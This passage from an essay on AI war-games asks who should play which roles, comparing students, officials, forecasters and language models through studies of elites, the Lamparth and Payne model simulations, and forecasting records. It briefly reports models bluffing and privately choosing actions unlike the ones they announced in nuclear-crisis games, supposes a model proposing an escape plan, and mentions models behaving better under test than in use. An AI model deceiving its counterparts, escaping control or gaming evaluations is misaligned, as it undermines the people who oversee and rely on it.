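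This result is less discouraging than it seems, because a poll taken a few months before a convention is hard to beat. In the two-sided conflicts, role-play only had to beat forecasters who did little better than chance. The players could also read the polls, which may partly explain the role-played convention's success. Still, hundreds of hours of role-play produced no information that newspaper readers lacked.

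AI war-games fall somewhere between a pay dispute and a party convention. Green's steel case suggests that role-play can handle ten people in a room if they belong to one organisation and have one decision to make, roughly as in RAND's crisis meetings. A game with two governments and several companies, each with its own aims and secrets, is closer to the convention. Organisers cannot use a poll to predict what those governments and companies will do, so role-play may still be the best method available, even if it is less accurate than it was for the nurses.

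## Experiments comparing leaders with students, the public and language models

Hardly any players in the role-play experiments were experienced. Political scientists have tested more directly whether easily recruited substitutes choose as decision-makers do, by putting the same decision to experienced and inexperienced people. These experiments are the best evidence on the question, although in most of them each person answers alone, with no opponent, which makes them more like a questionnaire than a war-game. Since 2024, researchers have run similar comparisons with language models.

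### How elites and the public react to a change

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Joshua Kertzer (2022) collected 26 studies that ran the same experiment on political elites and on a more easily recruited group, such as students or the general public. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. In each experiment, the researchers gave some randomly chosen participants a treatment, such as a newspaper opinion piece, and measured how much it changed their answers. Kertzer then checked whether the treatment affected elites and the other group by different amounts.

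He made 162 such comparisons and found a significant difference in 39. If the two groups always reacted identically, about eight of the 162 would still look significant by chance, so he applied a standard correction for multiple comparisons. After the correction, 19 of the 162 comparisons (11.7%) remained significant.

Kertzer also compared the foreign policy attitudes of 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the American public, using surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the two groups' views ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic characteristics. Much of the gap therefore came from what sort of people become leaders, rather than what they learned in the job. This helps organisers, because people with the background of a typical official are much easier to recruit than officials.

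Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, reanalysed the experiments and found that most treatments had no detectable effect on either elites or the public. Only 28 clearly changed the public's answers, and only 30 clearly changed the elites'. This makes the finding about reactions less reassuring, because two groups also appear to react alike when a treatment has no effect on them, as when an opinion piece persuades neither senators nor students.

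When Guntermann and Lenz set aside 23 treatments that they thought did not belong, such as placebos, and pooled similar ones from the same study, the share of significant differences rose from 12% to 23%. Among the 30 treatments that clearly affected elites, the share was 63%. That figure is probably too high, because selecting treatments with a clear effect on elites also selects those where chance exaggerated the effect. Guntermann and Lenz think that 30 cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

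Small samples are another reason for doubt. Suppose a treatment moves the public by 20 percentage points and elites by only 5. A study with 1,000 members of the public and 100 elites, each split evenly between treatment and control, would find a significant difference between the two effects only about 30% of the time. Guntermann and Lenz looked separately at studies with more than 50 elites and got much the same result (26%), but a sample of more than 50 can still be too small to detect such a gap.

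### Equal shifts from different starting points

Even if elites and the public always reacted identically, they might not make the same choices. Kertzer's main analysis concerns how much a change in the situation shifts people's answers, while most readers of a war-game look at the choices themselves. Two groups can shift by the same amount from different starting points, as in this invented example about delaying the release of an AI model:

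| Group | Would delay without a safety warning | Would delay after a warning | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company heads | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Students | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

By Kertzer's measure, the students are perfect substitutes for the company heads. But in a war-game that includes the warning, the students would delay 70% of the time and the company heads only 40%, a casting bias of 30 points. Running many games and taking the most common result worked well for Green's student role-players, but it would not help here, because the most common result among students would be to delay, which most company heads would not do.

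Kertzer's result is therefore most useful to organisers who compare two versions of a game, because a bias common to both versions cancels out. Goldblum and Reddie proposed such a comparison for hypersonic weapons.

Guntermann and Lenz also examined the answers of people in the control groups, who had received no treatment. These answers are closer to what a war-game records. Across the experiments, the elites' average answers correlated at 0.87 with everyone else's, so options that were popular with the public were usually popular with elites too. This held for domestic politics as well as foreign policy, and without adjusting for demographics.

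Two groups' answers can be highly correlated and still differ greatly. If 20%, 40% and 60% of students would accept three proposed treaties, and 40%, 60% and 80% of diplomats would, the correlation is a perfect 1. Yet support for every treaty is 20 percentage points higher among the diplomats, and a majority of diplomats, but not of students, would accept the second one. An organiser can infer from a high correlation that students would probably rank the options roughly as elites would, but not how often elites would choose any one of them.

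### Officers and students choose a defence against terrorism

Guntermann and Lenz mention one experiment in which the control groups made very different decisions. In it, Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006, *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*) gave military officers and students the same counterterrorism problem. It is also the experiment closest to a war-game, because the participants had to choose a policy for the US government.

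Vedlitz, Mintz and colleagues give the fullest account in their report, *Decision Making Under Conditions of Uncertainty*. The 50 officers were on a leadership course at the National Defense University. Most were lieutenant colonels or colonels, and one was a brigadier general. The 46 undergraduates came from political science courses at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. Each participant read on a computer that the administration had to decide which technology to pursue against weapons of mass destruction. They could choose sensors at border crossings, environmental monitors, equipment for local emergency responders, or nothing.

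The screen showed a grid of twelve closed boxes, with a separate box for each option's military, economic and political merits. Clicking on a box revealed a short assessment and a score between −10 and +10. The software recorded which boxes participants opened, and in what order. The researchers also varied two parts of the story at random. Some participants read that the technologies would almost certainly work, and others that they might not. Some read that there was a 90% chance that Congress would fund at least one option, and others read the equivalent statement that there was a 10% chance that it would fund none.

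| Choice | Students | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Border sensors | 15 | 30 |
| Environmental monitors | 3 | 3 |
| Local emergency responders | 12 | 13 |
| Do nothing | 16 | 4 |

Doing nothing was the students' most common choice, but only four officers chose it. The gap is 27 percentage points, though because the samples were small, the true gap could plausibly be between about 11 and 42 points. An organiser who had used only students would have concluded that the government might well do nothing.

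The officers also used less information, opening about nine of the twelve boxes on average, while the students opened more than eleven. The officers were more likely to settle for an option that was good enough, and the students to look for the best one. The researchers scored doing nothing as the best option because it had the highest total in the grid. So the students did better on the task as set, which made them worse substitutes for the officers.

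Vedlitz and colleagues offer several explanations. Officers train to act quickly, they may believe that any response to terrorism is better than none, and people with experience of budgets do not leave money unspent. These are all professional habits, which a student could lack even after reading everything the officers knew about border sensors.

The experiment also contains a real case of similar shifts from different starting points. The positive wording about Congress made both groups more likely to pick what the researchers counted as the correct option. In one analysis the share rose from 15% to 46% among students and from 11% to 38% among officers, though the definition of "correct" differed slightly between the two groups. The wording affected the groups in much the same way, but they responded differently to uncertainty about the technology. Officers who read that it might fail tended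 to study one option at a time, whereas students who read the same warning compared all the options on one criterion before moving to the next.

Mintz and colleagues conclude that using students to play national security officials may bias the results, though students might reasonably represent the public. That seems right, but their experiment covers only one decision, and Vedlitz and colleagues mention that an earlier experiment with the same software produced similar results for students and Air Force commanders. The officers in the Mintz experiment were also substitutes, because a president chooses counterterrorism policy, and not all presidents share a colonel's preference for action. The experiment shows that students and officers can choose very differently, but not which group chooses more like a president.

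### Diplomats who turn down bad deals

*The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, by LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, tested the common expectation that experienced negotiators are more self-interested than students. It studied 102 American policy and business elites, who had an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. The elites played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts the proposal or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A purely self-interested second player would therefore accept even a very small share.

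The elites rejected low offers more often than undergraduates and members of the public. They also made higher offers, apparently because they expected other people to reject low ones. Elites with more experience tended to demand even more. Students standing in for these elites would therefore offer too little and accept low offers too often, which an organiser might not expect. Telling the students to "be ruthless, like a real diplomat" could easily make them less realistic.

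The outcome of an AI war-game often depends on whether rivals can agree to a pause or a treaty. Students who play governments may accept lopsided terms that a real negotiator would refuse, but they wouldn't necessarily reach more agreements, because elites also make more generous offers. Suppose, as an invented example, that students typically offer 30% of the benefits and accept anything above 25%, while diplomats offer 45% and accept anything above 40%. Two students would reach a deal, and so would two diplomats, but on different terms. A diplomat would reject a student's offer. Replacing only some of a game's students with experienced people could therefore cause more talks to fail than using all students or all diplomats.

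The ultimatum game is much simpler than negotiating a treaty, and the participants in LeVeck and colleagues' study bargained for themselves, not for a country. A diplomat under a president's instructions may have to accept a deal they find personally insulting.

Experiments on individuals also leave out much of what makes officials' decisions different. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) reports that legislators seem to have accurate beliefs about a policy by the time they vote on it. It attributes this to the legislature's institutions and procedures, since the legislators had no more prior expertise than the public and were no better at learning. This may be one reason Kertzer found so few differences. A legislator who answers a questionnaire alone is without the committees and staff who would normally inform the vote. The same is true of a legislator who joins a war-game for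 an afternoon, unless the organiser supplies briefings, as RAND does.

Officials can also misjudge the public. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, found that foreign policy elites underestimate how much cues from international organisations affect public opinion. Those who see the public as isolationist underestimated public approval the most. The errors came mostly from such stereotypes, and less from elites assuming that the public shares their views.

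Because of this misconception, a former official is a doubtful choice to play the public or the press, and may play them as a stereotype. But the misconception is an advantage when the former official plays an official, because real officials tend to share it. The American team's faith in bombing was an advantage in the Sigma games for the same reason.

### Language models against 48 teams of people

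Language models are cheap to run and always available, and they can play a game hundreds of times. RAND tried replacing human players with computer models as early as the 1950s. Those models played more "rationally" but also used nuclear weapons more often.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful comparison of language models with people. The researchers recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a simulated crisis near Taiwan in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The president wanted, in order of importance, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

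The game had two moves. In the first, the team set rules for when the ships could fire and whether to use a new AI-controlled weapon. By the second, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The team then had to recommend what to do next. Teams could choose from 21 actions over the two moves. Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training, and whether China responded by escalating or by trying to keep things as they were.

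Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then played the same game separately. In each game, one model wrote the whole discussion among six imaginary team members, with backgrounds like those of the real players, and then stated the team's choices. Each model played 80 games in each configuration.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by people (out of 21) | Did the crew's training affect choices? | Aggressive in move two after restraint in move one |
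|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | No | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | Yes | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | No | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | No | 86% |

The weapon's accuracy did not affect the choices of the people or the models, but China's response affected them all. GPT-4o reacted to the same changes as the human teams and ignored the same ones, but it differed from them in how often it chose 12 of the 21 actions. GPT-3.5 made the choices most similar to the human teams', but showed one reaction that they did not. Models, like students, can resemble the people they stand in for in how often they choose each action but not in how they react to changes, or the reverse.

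The test for counting actions as matching was also lenient. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, if about half the teams chose an action, the human and simulated rates had to differ by around 18 percentage points to be significantly different. Some of the "matches" are probably smaller differences that the experiment could not detect.

The study's results are mixed, although people often summarise it as showing that the models were more aggressive than the experts. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless the Chinese fired first, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting. In the second move, all three were more likely to increase arms production. When the researchers added the president's priorities to GPT-3.5's instructions, it fired at Chinese vessels more often, even though one of the priorities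 was to avoid escalation.

The models also chose fewer aggressive actions when they stated a decision without writing a discussion first. Longer discussions brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human level of aggression but made GPT-4o more aggressive than people. They also led all three models to choose more actions in total than people did. An organiser could therefore change how aggressive the simulated government is by changing the length of its discussions.

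In the discussions, the imaginary advisers made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Changing who the advisers were made no significant difference to the actions the models chose, even when the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or every member as an aggressive sociopath.

That is a serious problem for casting, because the reason to put a particular person in a seat is that someone else would choose differently. A model that makes the same choices whatever description it receives is effectively the same player in every seat. The result may not apply to newer models, or to set-ups where a separate model plays each adviser. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to hold better discussions, but doubted that this would make their strategic preferences predictable.

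### Newer models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three later models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals, loosely based on the Cold War, in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced its intended action and privately chose its actual one. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally an accident made a chosen action more violent, and the rival did not know it was an accident.

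These models were much less bland than the committees of 2024. Over 329 turns they produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times the length of the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. They bluffed, kept track of whether the rival's announcements were honest, and planned around its likely reactions. They never chose to accommodate the rival or withdraw, and under pressure they at most reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give in.

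The models differed greatly, and their behaviour depended on the scenario. Claude won all three games against GPT-5.2 that had no deadline and lost all three that had one. GPT-5.2 seemed passive in open-ended crises but would use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it was about to lose. Someone who cast it as a cautious president after testing it only in open-ended crises would not have expected this. Choosing a company's model is therefore part of casting the game, and a model that resembles a leader in one scenario may not in another.

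Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) reported the results in March with the labels "calculating hawk" for Claude, "Jekyll and Hyde" for GPT-5.2 and "madman" for Gemini. It also cautioned that the scenarios were extreme, often with a regime facing destruction, and that the researchers had not used the companies' best models. The roles may also have contributed to the results, since Payne gave one of the rivals a leader willing to take risks.

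No people played Payne's game, so nobody knows whether officials would have backed down in the same scenarios. Real leaders have sometimes done so, but a game that ends with a winner and a loser may discourage people as well as models from withdrawing. Payne considers such simulations a powerful tool only if researchers calibrate them against how people are known to reason. The obvious next step is to give his scenarios to a few dozen teams of people like those in Lamparth's study.

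A simpler design would make that comparison easier. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a crisis between two fictional countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds are fixed, and the model decides only what the nuclear-armed country does in the tenth and last. Because the model makes just one decision, its errors cannot accumulate. Officials could answer the same question in a few minutes.

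The researchers used this design to vary only the language of the instructions. They suggest asking in Japanese in their subtitle, which indicates that the choice of language can matter. This is a problem for an organiser who wants a model to play the Chinese president in a game held in English. If the model chooses differently in Chinese, the organiser has to pick a version without evidence of which one better represents the president.

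### The CIA's simulated leaders

The CIA and In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, have used language models alongside human players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes software in which a model can act as a player, advise a human player, invent new events or judge the results. Players can take any action they can describe, as in most AI war-games. The team has also built characters based on past foreign leaders, using public sources such as Wikipedia for their politics, leadership style and decision-making.

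In an April 2025 game, six people worked on a geopolitical crisis, each with an assistant based on GPT-4o. They could choose an assistant with a particular temperament, such as a pacifist, an aggressor or a strategist. The temperaments showed in the advice, sometimes even when the player had not asked for anything of the kind. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey had received a suggestion that they had not already considered. (Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so presumably only four people answered.)

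This finding is compatible with Lamparth's result on pacifists and sociopaths because the two projects measured different things. An assistant can write in an aggressive style, and list military options on request, without being more likely to choose war when it has to decide. The Snow Globe team also found that the underlying model could override the character. Mistral 7B, a small model, kept drifting towards diplomacy even when this did not suit its character. The larger GPT-3.5 did so less, and the team found that larger models often captured characters more faithfully.

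Brennan and colleagues report that adding characters can considerably change the course of a game. They do not report whether the simulated leaders made the same choices as the real ones. This would be hard to test with famous historical figures, because a model trained on accounts of a crisis may repeat what happened. In any case, the team aimed to help intelligence officers, not to reproduce the expertise of human specialists.

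*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) concludes that giving a model a richer description of a person does not make it answer as that person would. As the title implies, the model tends to give the average answer to each question instead. This is a worse fault in a war-game than in an opinion poll, because a president is a single, unusual person.

Models also represent the differences between people poorly. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) reports that simulated publics may show familiar political divisions without the diversity of a real population. Labelling the ends of a left-right scale more clearly made the divisions look more human but did not restore the diversity. Suppose seven out of ten plausible future US presidents would sign a treaty 90% of the time and the other three would sign it 10% of the time. The chance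 that a future president signs is then 66%, but an organiser whose model always plays the typical president would see the treaty signed 90% of the time.

### Filling an empty seat with a model

No published comparison shows that language models are better than an informed amateur at choosing as a particular leader would. Organisers will be most tempted to use a model for a role that nobody suitable can fill, where the realistic alternative is usually a colleague who has read some articles about, say, the Chinese leadership. A model may well have absorbed more about Chinese politics than that colleague, and embarrassment will not affect how it plays the role, but knowing more about a leader does not necessarily mean making the choices that leader would make.

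Some results with models are more encouraging, but they concern a different task. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) argues for using models when a shock disrupts the usual ways of measuring something. Experts in such surveys judge how things stand, which is more like the work of an adviser or a facilitator than that of a president. A model might therefore be better at briefing a player than at replacing one.

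Whether a model is good enough depends on the purpose of the game. For teaching, it only has to be a credible opponent for the human players. For exploration, it can suggest moves that the human players have missed, as one apparently did for the CIA's players. An organiser exploring options should use several different models, because a single one may keep making the typical choice. For forecasting, a model's choices shouldn't count as evidence about the real leader until somebody has tested the model on that leader's decisions.

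Such a test is possible where the leader's decisions are public. The organiser could collect decisions the leader made after the model's training data ended, describe each situation without revealing the outcome, and ask both the model and the colleague to choose. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) applies a similar idea to politicians whose votes are on record. But as with Green's negotiators, a useful comparison could take about 80 decisions from each player, and few heads of AI companies have made that many public decisions like those in a war-game.

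Language models are easy to run many times, which can create false confidence in the results if no one has tested how well the models represent real leaders. An organiser could run a thousand games overnight and report that the Chinese president rejected a treaty in 71% of them, with a margin of error of about three points. That margin would leave out the bias from having a model play the president, which could be 40 points. The organiser would learn more by having a human play the president in some games and a model in others. If the two chose differently, the organiser would at least know that the result depends on who plays the role.

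No human is a natural choice to play the AI in a war-game. A language model is at least the same broad kind of system, and it might suggest options open to software that a person would overlook. But it would still be playing a more capable system with unknown goals, and its training data includes many stories about how such systems behave. If it proposed a plan to escape, an organiser could not easily tell whether the plan came from insight into its own situation or from science fiction.

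## What goes wrong when players know too little about AI

Unlike a language model playing a president, many human players have not read much about AI, and some do not realise how little they know. Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the US Naval War College, described this problem in a 2009 talk, *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*. He had new military concepts in mind, but his argument applies more strongly to AI war-games because their most important technology does not exist yet.

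What an organiser can learn from a game about a new capability depends on who plays. With expert players, the organiser can explore how the capability would work when used well and where it might still fall short. With other players, the organiser can see how decision-makers "flail around" with something they do not understand, and therefore what training they need. Downes-Martin considers both worth knowing. But an organiser who runs a game with novices may mistakenly read the result as if experts had produced it.

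Suppose players acting as a government learn that a new AI model can find security flaws in almost any software. They spend the round threatening to retaliate against anyone who uses it for an attack, and hackers then shut down the power grid. An expert might have had the model search the grid's software first, so that engineers could repair the flaws. If the organiser concludes that such models favour attackers, they may be mistaking the players' lack of knowledge about computer security for an effect of the technology.

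Downes-Martin expects most games about new concepts to flounder, because few experts exist to invite. He also thinks organisers will find this hard to notice, because the non-experts playing believe they are experts.

### Do the least able overrate themselves?

For that last claim he relies on a 1999 paper by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning. They tested students on humour, grammar and logic, and asked how they thought they compared with the others. Students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Those in the top quarter slightly underrated themselves. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need much the same skill to judge whether they have done a task well as to do it well.

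Part of this pattern would appear even without any such effect. Suppose every student guesses that they are at the 65th percentile, because most people think they are a little better than average. The bottom quarter would overrate themselves by about 53 points and the top quarter would underrate themselves by about 23, even though nobody has less insight than anybody else. Luck adds to the pattern, since a good student with a reasonable opinion of their ability can land in the bottom quarter after a bad day. The psychologists Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller raised objections of this kind in 2002. In 2006, Burson, Larrick and Klayman found that on difficult tasks most people rated themselves low, so the best performers misjudged their rank more than the worst did.

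The objections weaken the claim that people who know little can't tell how little they know, but they don't help an organiser much in finding experts. If everyone rates themselves about the same, the ratings are almost useless for this. The result for difficult tasks suggests that players will overrate themselves mainly on subjects that seem easy, and AI may seem easier than it is to people who use a chatbot every day.

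Downes-Martin says that several players in a game called UC-04 claimed world-class expertise in 20 or more new concepts. He recommends asking players to rate their own expertise when they register, and considering an online test as well. For an AI war-game, a test with a few questions would probably be enough, such as what a thief could do with a stolen copy of a model, or why a model might behave better in tests than in use.

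His other remedies are harder to apply to AI. He would include only a few new concepts in each game, but an AI war-game may combine automated research, models with hidden goals, stolen models and AI hackers in one afternoon. He would look for players who know at least two of the concepts, because a game is too short for one expert to teach another. He would also label each team's moves with the expertise the team actually had, which takes little effort and would make AI war-game reports much easier to interpret.

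He also wants the same core players to repeat a game until they become competent. Players would flounder less, but the organiser would learn about fewer people. The players would also become experts in AI as the game portrays it, including any mistakes the facilitator makes, such as believing that stolen models are useless without their original engineers.

### When the real leader is ignorant too

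Ignorance may not make a player worse, though these remedies are based on the assumption that it does. A player who flounders may faithfully represent a president who would also flounder. In a game meant to forecast what governments will do, replacing that player with an expert could make the forecast worse. In the Sigma games, the American team represented Washington well partly because it shared Washington's misplaced faith in bombing.

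An informed player cannot easily solve this by pretending to know less. Downes-Martin cites research that found people cannot accurately estimate how they would have behaved with different information, even when they are introspective and have an incentive to get it right. An AI researcher playing a president who has never heard of models cheating on tests would have to make that kind of estimate.

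But an ignorant player represents an ignorant leader only if both make the same mistakes. Two people might do equally badly on a test about AI, yet one may believe every company announcement while the other dismisses them all as hype. A president's mistakes also come from particular sources, such as a trusted aide or a company head who calls often, and a player picked for knowing little will have got their ideas elsewhere.

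Leaders also have advisers. Suppose a company tells the president that its new model can do all the work of its research staff, and asks for public money and priority access to electricity. Before seeing any evidence, everyone thinks there is a 20% chance that the claim is true. The company then publishes an impressive test result. A company with such a model would have a result like this 90% of the time, so what matters is how often a company without one would have it too. (All the numbers are invented.)

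The informed player knows that the company picked the test and may have trained the model on similar questions, and so thinks a company making a false claim would still get such a result 45% of the time. The result is therefore only twice as likely if the claim is true, which raises the player's confidence in the claim from 20% to 33%. The uninformed player thinks a company making a false claim would get such a result only 5% of the time, and becomes 82% confident.

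The uninformed leader would have made the same mistake alone, but advisers explain the weakness of the test, which brings the leader to 33% as well. They also have government testers give the model new tasks. It would pass 90% of the time if the claim is true and 9% of the time if it is false. A pass would raise the leader's confidence to 83%, and a failure would reduce it to 5%. If each of them supports the company only when the claim seems more likely true than false, they act quite differently:

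| Who decides | Confidence after the company's test | Next step | Chance of supporting the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed player | 33% | Refuses | 0% |
| Uninformed player | 82% | Agrees | 100% |
| Uninformed leader with good advisers | 33% | Orders a second test and agrees if the model passes | 36% |

The casting bias is 64 percentage points for the uninformed player and 36 for the informed one. The informed player still misrepresents the leader because nobody in the game offered a second test. With that option, the informed player would act exactly as the leader does. The uninformed player would too, if they also had a good adviser and followed the advice. An organiser might therefore gain more from adding an adviser and some testers than from finding a better-informed player to act as president.

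But if the real leader ignores advisers, an uninformed player acting alone is the right choice. To choose correctly, organisers have to find out whose advice the leader takes, which they can't do by learning more about AI.

### Technical claims in RAND's games

Players in RAND's Two Moonshots games faced almost the same decision about an American company that said it had built AGI. They also had to judge the less obvious claim that somebody could build AGI within a year, because how alarming China's rival programme was depended on it. Predd and colleagues report that players recognised that they needed to judge whether such claims were true.

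Players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they thought "AGI" meant. Those who believed that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage favoured an aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players also disagreed about what was holding AI companies back. Many recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and some looked for ways to give them access to sensitive or even classified data.

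Knowing more about AI would have resolved only some of the players' disagreement. As Smith and colleagues point out, some definitions of AGI require a system to match people at every intellectual task, while others emphasise how quickly it could surpass them. Experts have not agreed on a definition, so a panel of them could split in the same way. But an expert could have told the players what evidence to ask the company for.

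Girven writes that even experienced policymakers struggled with the combination of technical and geopolitical uncertainty. He does not compare them with AI specialists, so they may have struggled because they lacked technical knowledge or because the problem was very hard. Either way, they were sensible to want a trustworthy way to check a company's claims.

In the games about AI agents that nobody controls, the players wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but did not know which it was, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. They also noted that most people with AI expertise work for private companies, and that the government might need those companies' help to understand the agents. A real committee might well start from the same list, but it could also call a department that has a better one. Players cannot do that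 unless the organiser has prepared an answer.

The expert who briefs RAND's players also answers their questions, as an adviser would. This partly makes up for how little the players know about AI, but it gives one person a lot of influence. If the expert is wrong about how fast rogue agents could spread, every group of players that hears the briefing will be wrong in the same direction.

People who follow AI closely can also be wrong about it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on public information has a flawed picture, because companies don't publish everything they know about their models. This matters most for players representing AI companies, because a player from a think tank has to imagine the unreleased model that a real company head has seen. It matters less for a player representing a government official if the real official also depends on what companies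 choose to disclose.

### Who has predicted AI progress best

A player's beliefs about the speed of AI progress can settle a close decision. A player who is acting as a company head and considering a three-month delay will expect to lose little if the next big advance seems years away, but a lot if a rival might make it by spring. Past forecasts give some idea of which groups have realistic beliefs.

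In 2022, a tournament on threats to humanity asked 169 people to predict, among other things, how well AI would do on several tests. Some were experts in the subjects concerned. Others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what actually happened:

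| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were too pessimistic about AI, the superforecasters much more so. But across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, though individual forecasters did no better than they would have by simply assuming that current trends would continue.

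Experts may simply expect faster technological progress than superforecasters do, which would explain why they did better on AI but worse on green technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected the price of green hydrogen to fall more than it did, and their forecast was further off than the superforecasters'.

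The tournament also found no relation between accuracy on these short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. An organiser who recruits players with good forecasting records could therefore get a group that fears AI or one that doesn't.

More recent forecasts by AI researchers have also been too slow. In a December 2024 survey, their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

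The researchers in that survey may not be the experts an organiser has in mind. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of those invited responded, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because their employers now publish less in the places where the survey recruited. The answers also varied a lot with the wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date 56 years later.

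Experts on a more recent panel were less far off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month, and its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast allowed for an early success but hardly suggested one within a year.

Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, scored about 18 months of predictions by several groups. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it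 reached 94% by September.

Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. This comparison is looser than the others because public statements don't come with probabilities and people remember some statements better than others. The leaders also had the advantage of having seen models that nobody outside their companies had. The *AI 2027* scenario did well too, with progress 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

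Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was about right for two of five tests, including FrontierMath, and fairly close for two more. On the fifth, a hacking test called Cybench, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low, partly because some of them had not extended the existing trend. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far, so people who underestimated the models did not necessarily misjudge their economic effects.

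The group with the best forecasting record won't necessarily make the best players. A president who expects AI to improve as slowly as the public expects would be better represented by a player who makes the same mistake, and a company head by one who is slightly too optimistic. Accurate forecasting matters most for the people who write the scenario and decide what the AI can do, because their errors affect every player.

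### Predicting a government's decision

Forecasting a technology is also a different skill from forecasting what a government or a company will do about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the superforecasters on the current panel earned the title in geopolitical tournaments. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Superforecasters may therefore be among the best at predicting how a government will react to AI, even though they were the most wrong about AI itself.

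AI systems can now forecast at least as well as some of the best human forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. One of the contest's questions was whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. A war-game organiser could ask such a system how likely a real government is to take the step that players have just taken, and ask the players to explain their choice if the system gives a very low probability.

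Technical experts have no comparable record of predicting decisions. In Green and Armstrong's experiments, specialists who predicted the outcome of a conflict without acting it out were hardly more accurate than students.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop where six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. They were to assume that someone in the United States builds one by 2035. To count as leading the project, the government would have to both decide when training starts and stops and acquire the finished model. The forecasters gave an average estimate of 28%, and the policy experts gave 40%.

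With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance, and nobody can score the forecasts yet. The participants were very unsure, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%. Three hours of discussion and a list of 35 earlier inventions barely changed anyone's mind. The list could support very different answers, since the government led 78% of the very large projects on it but only 23% of past advances in AI.

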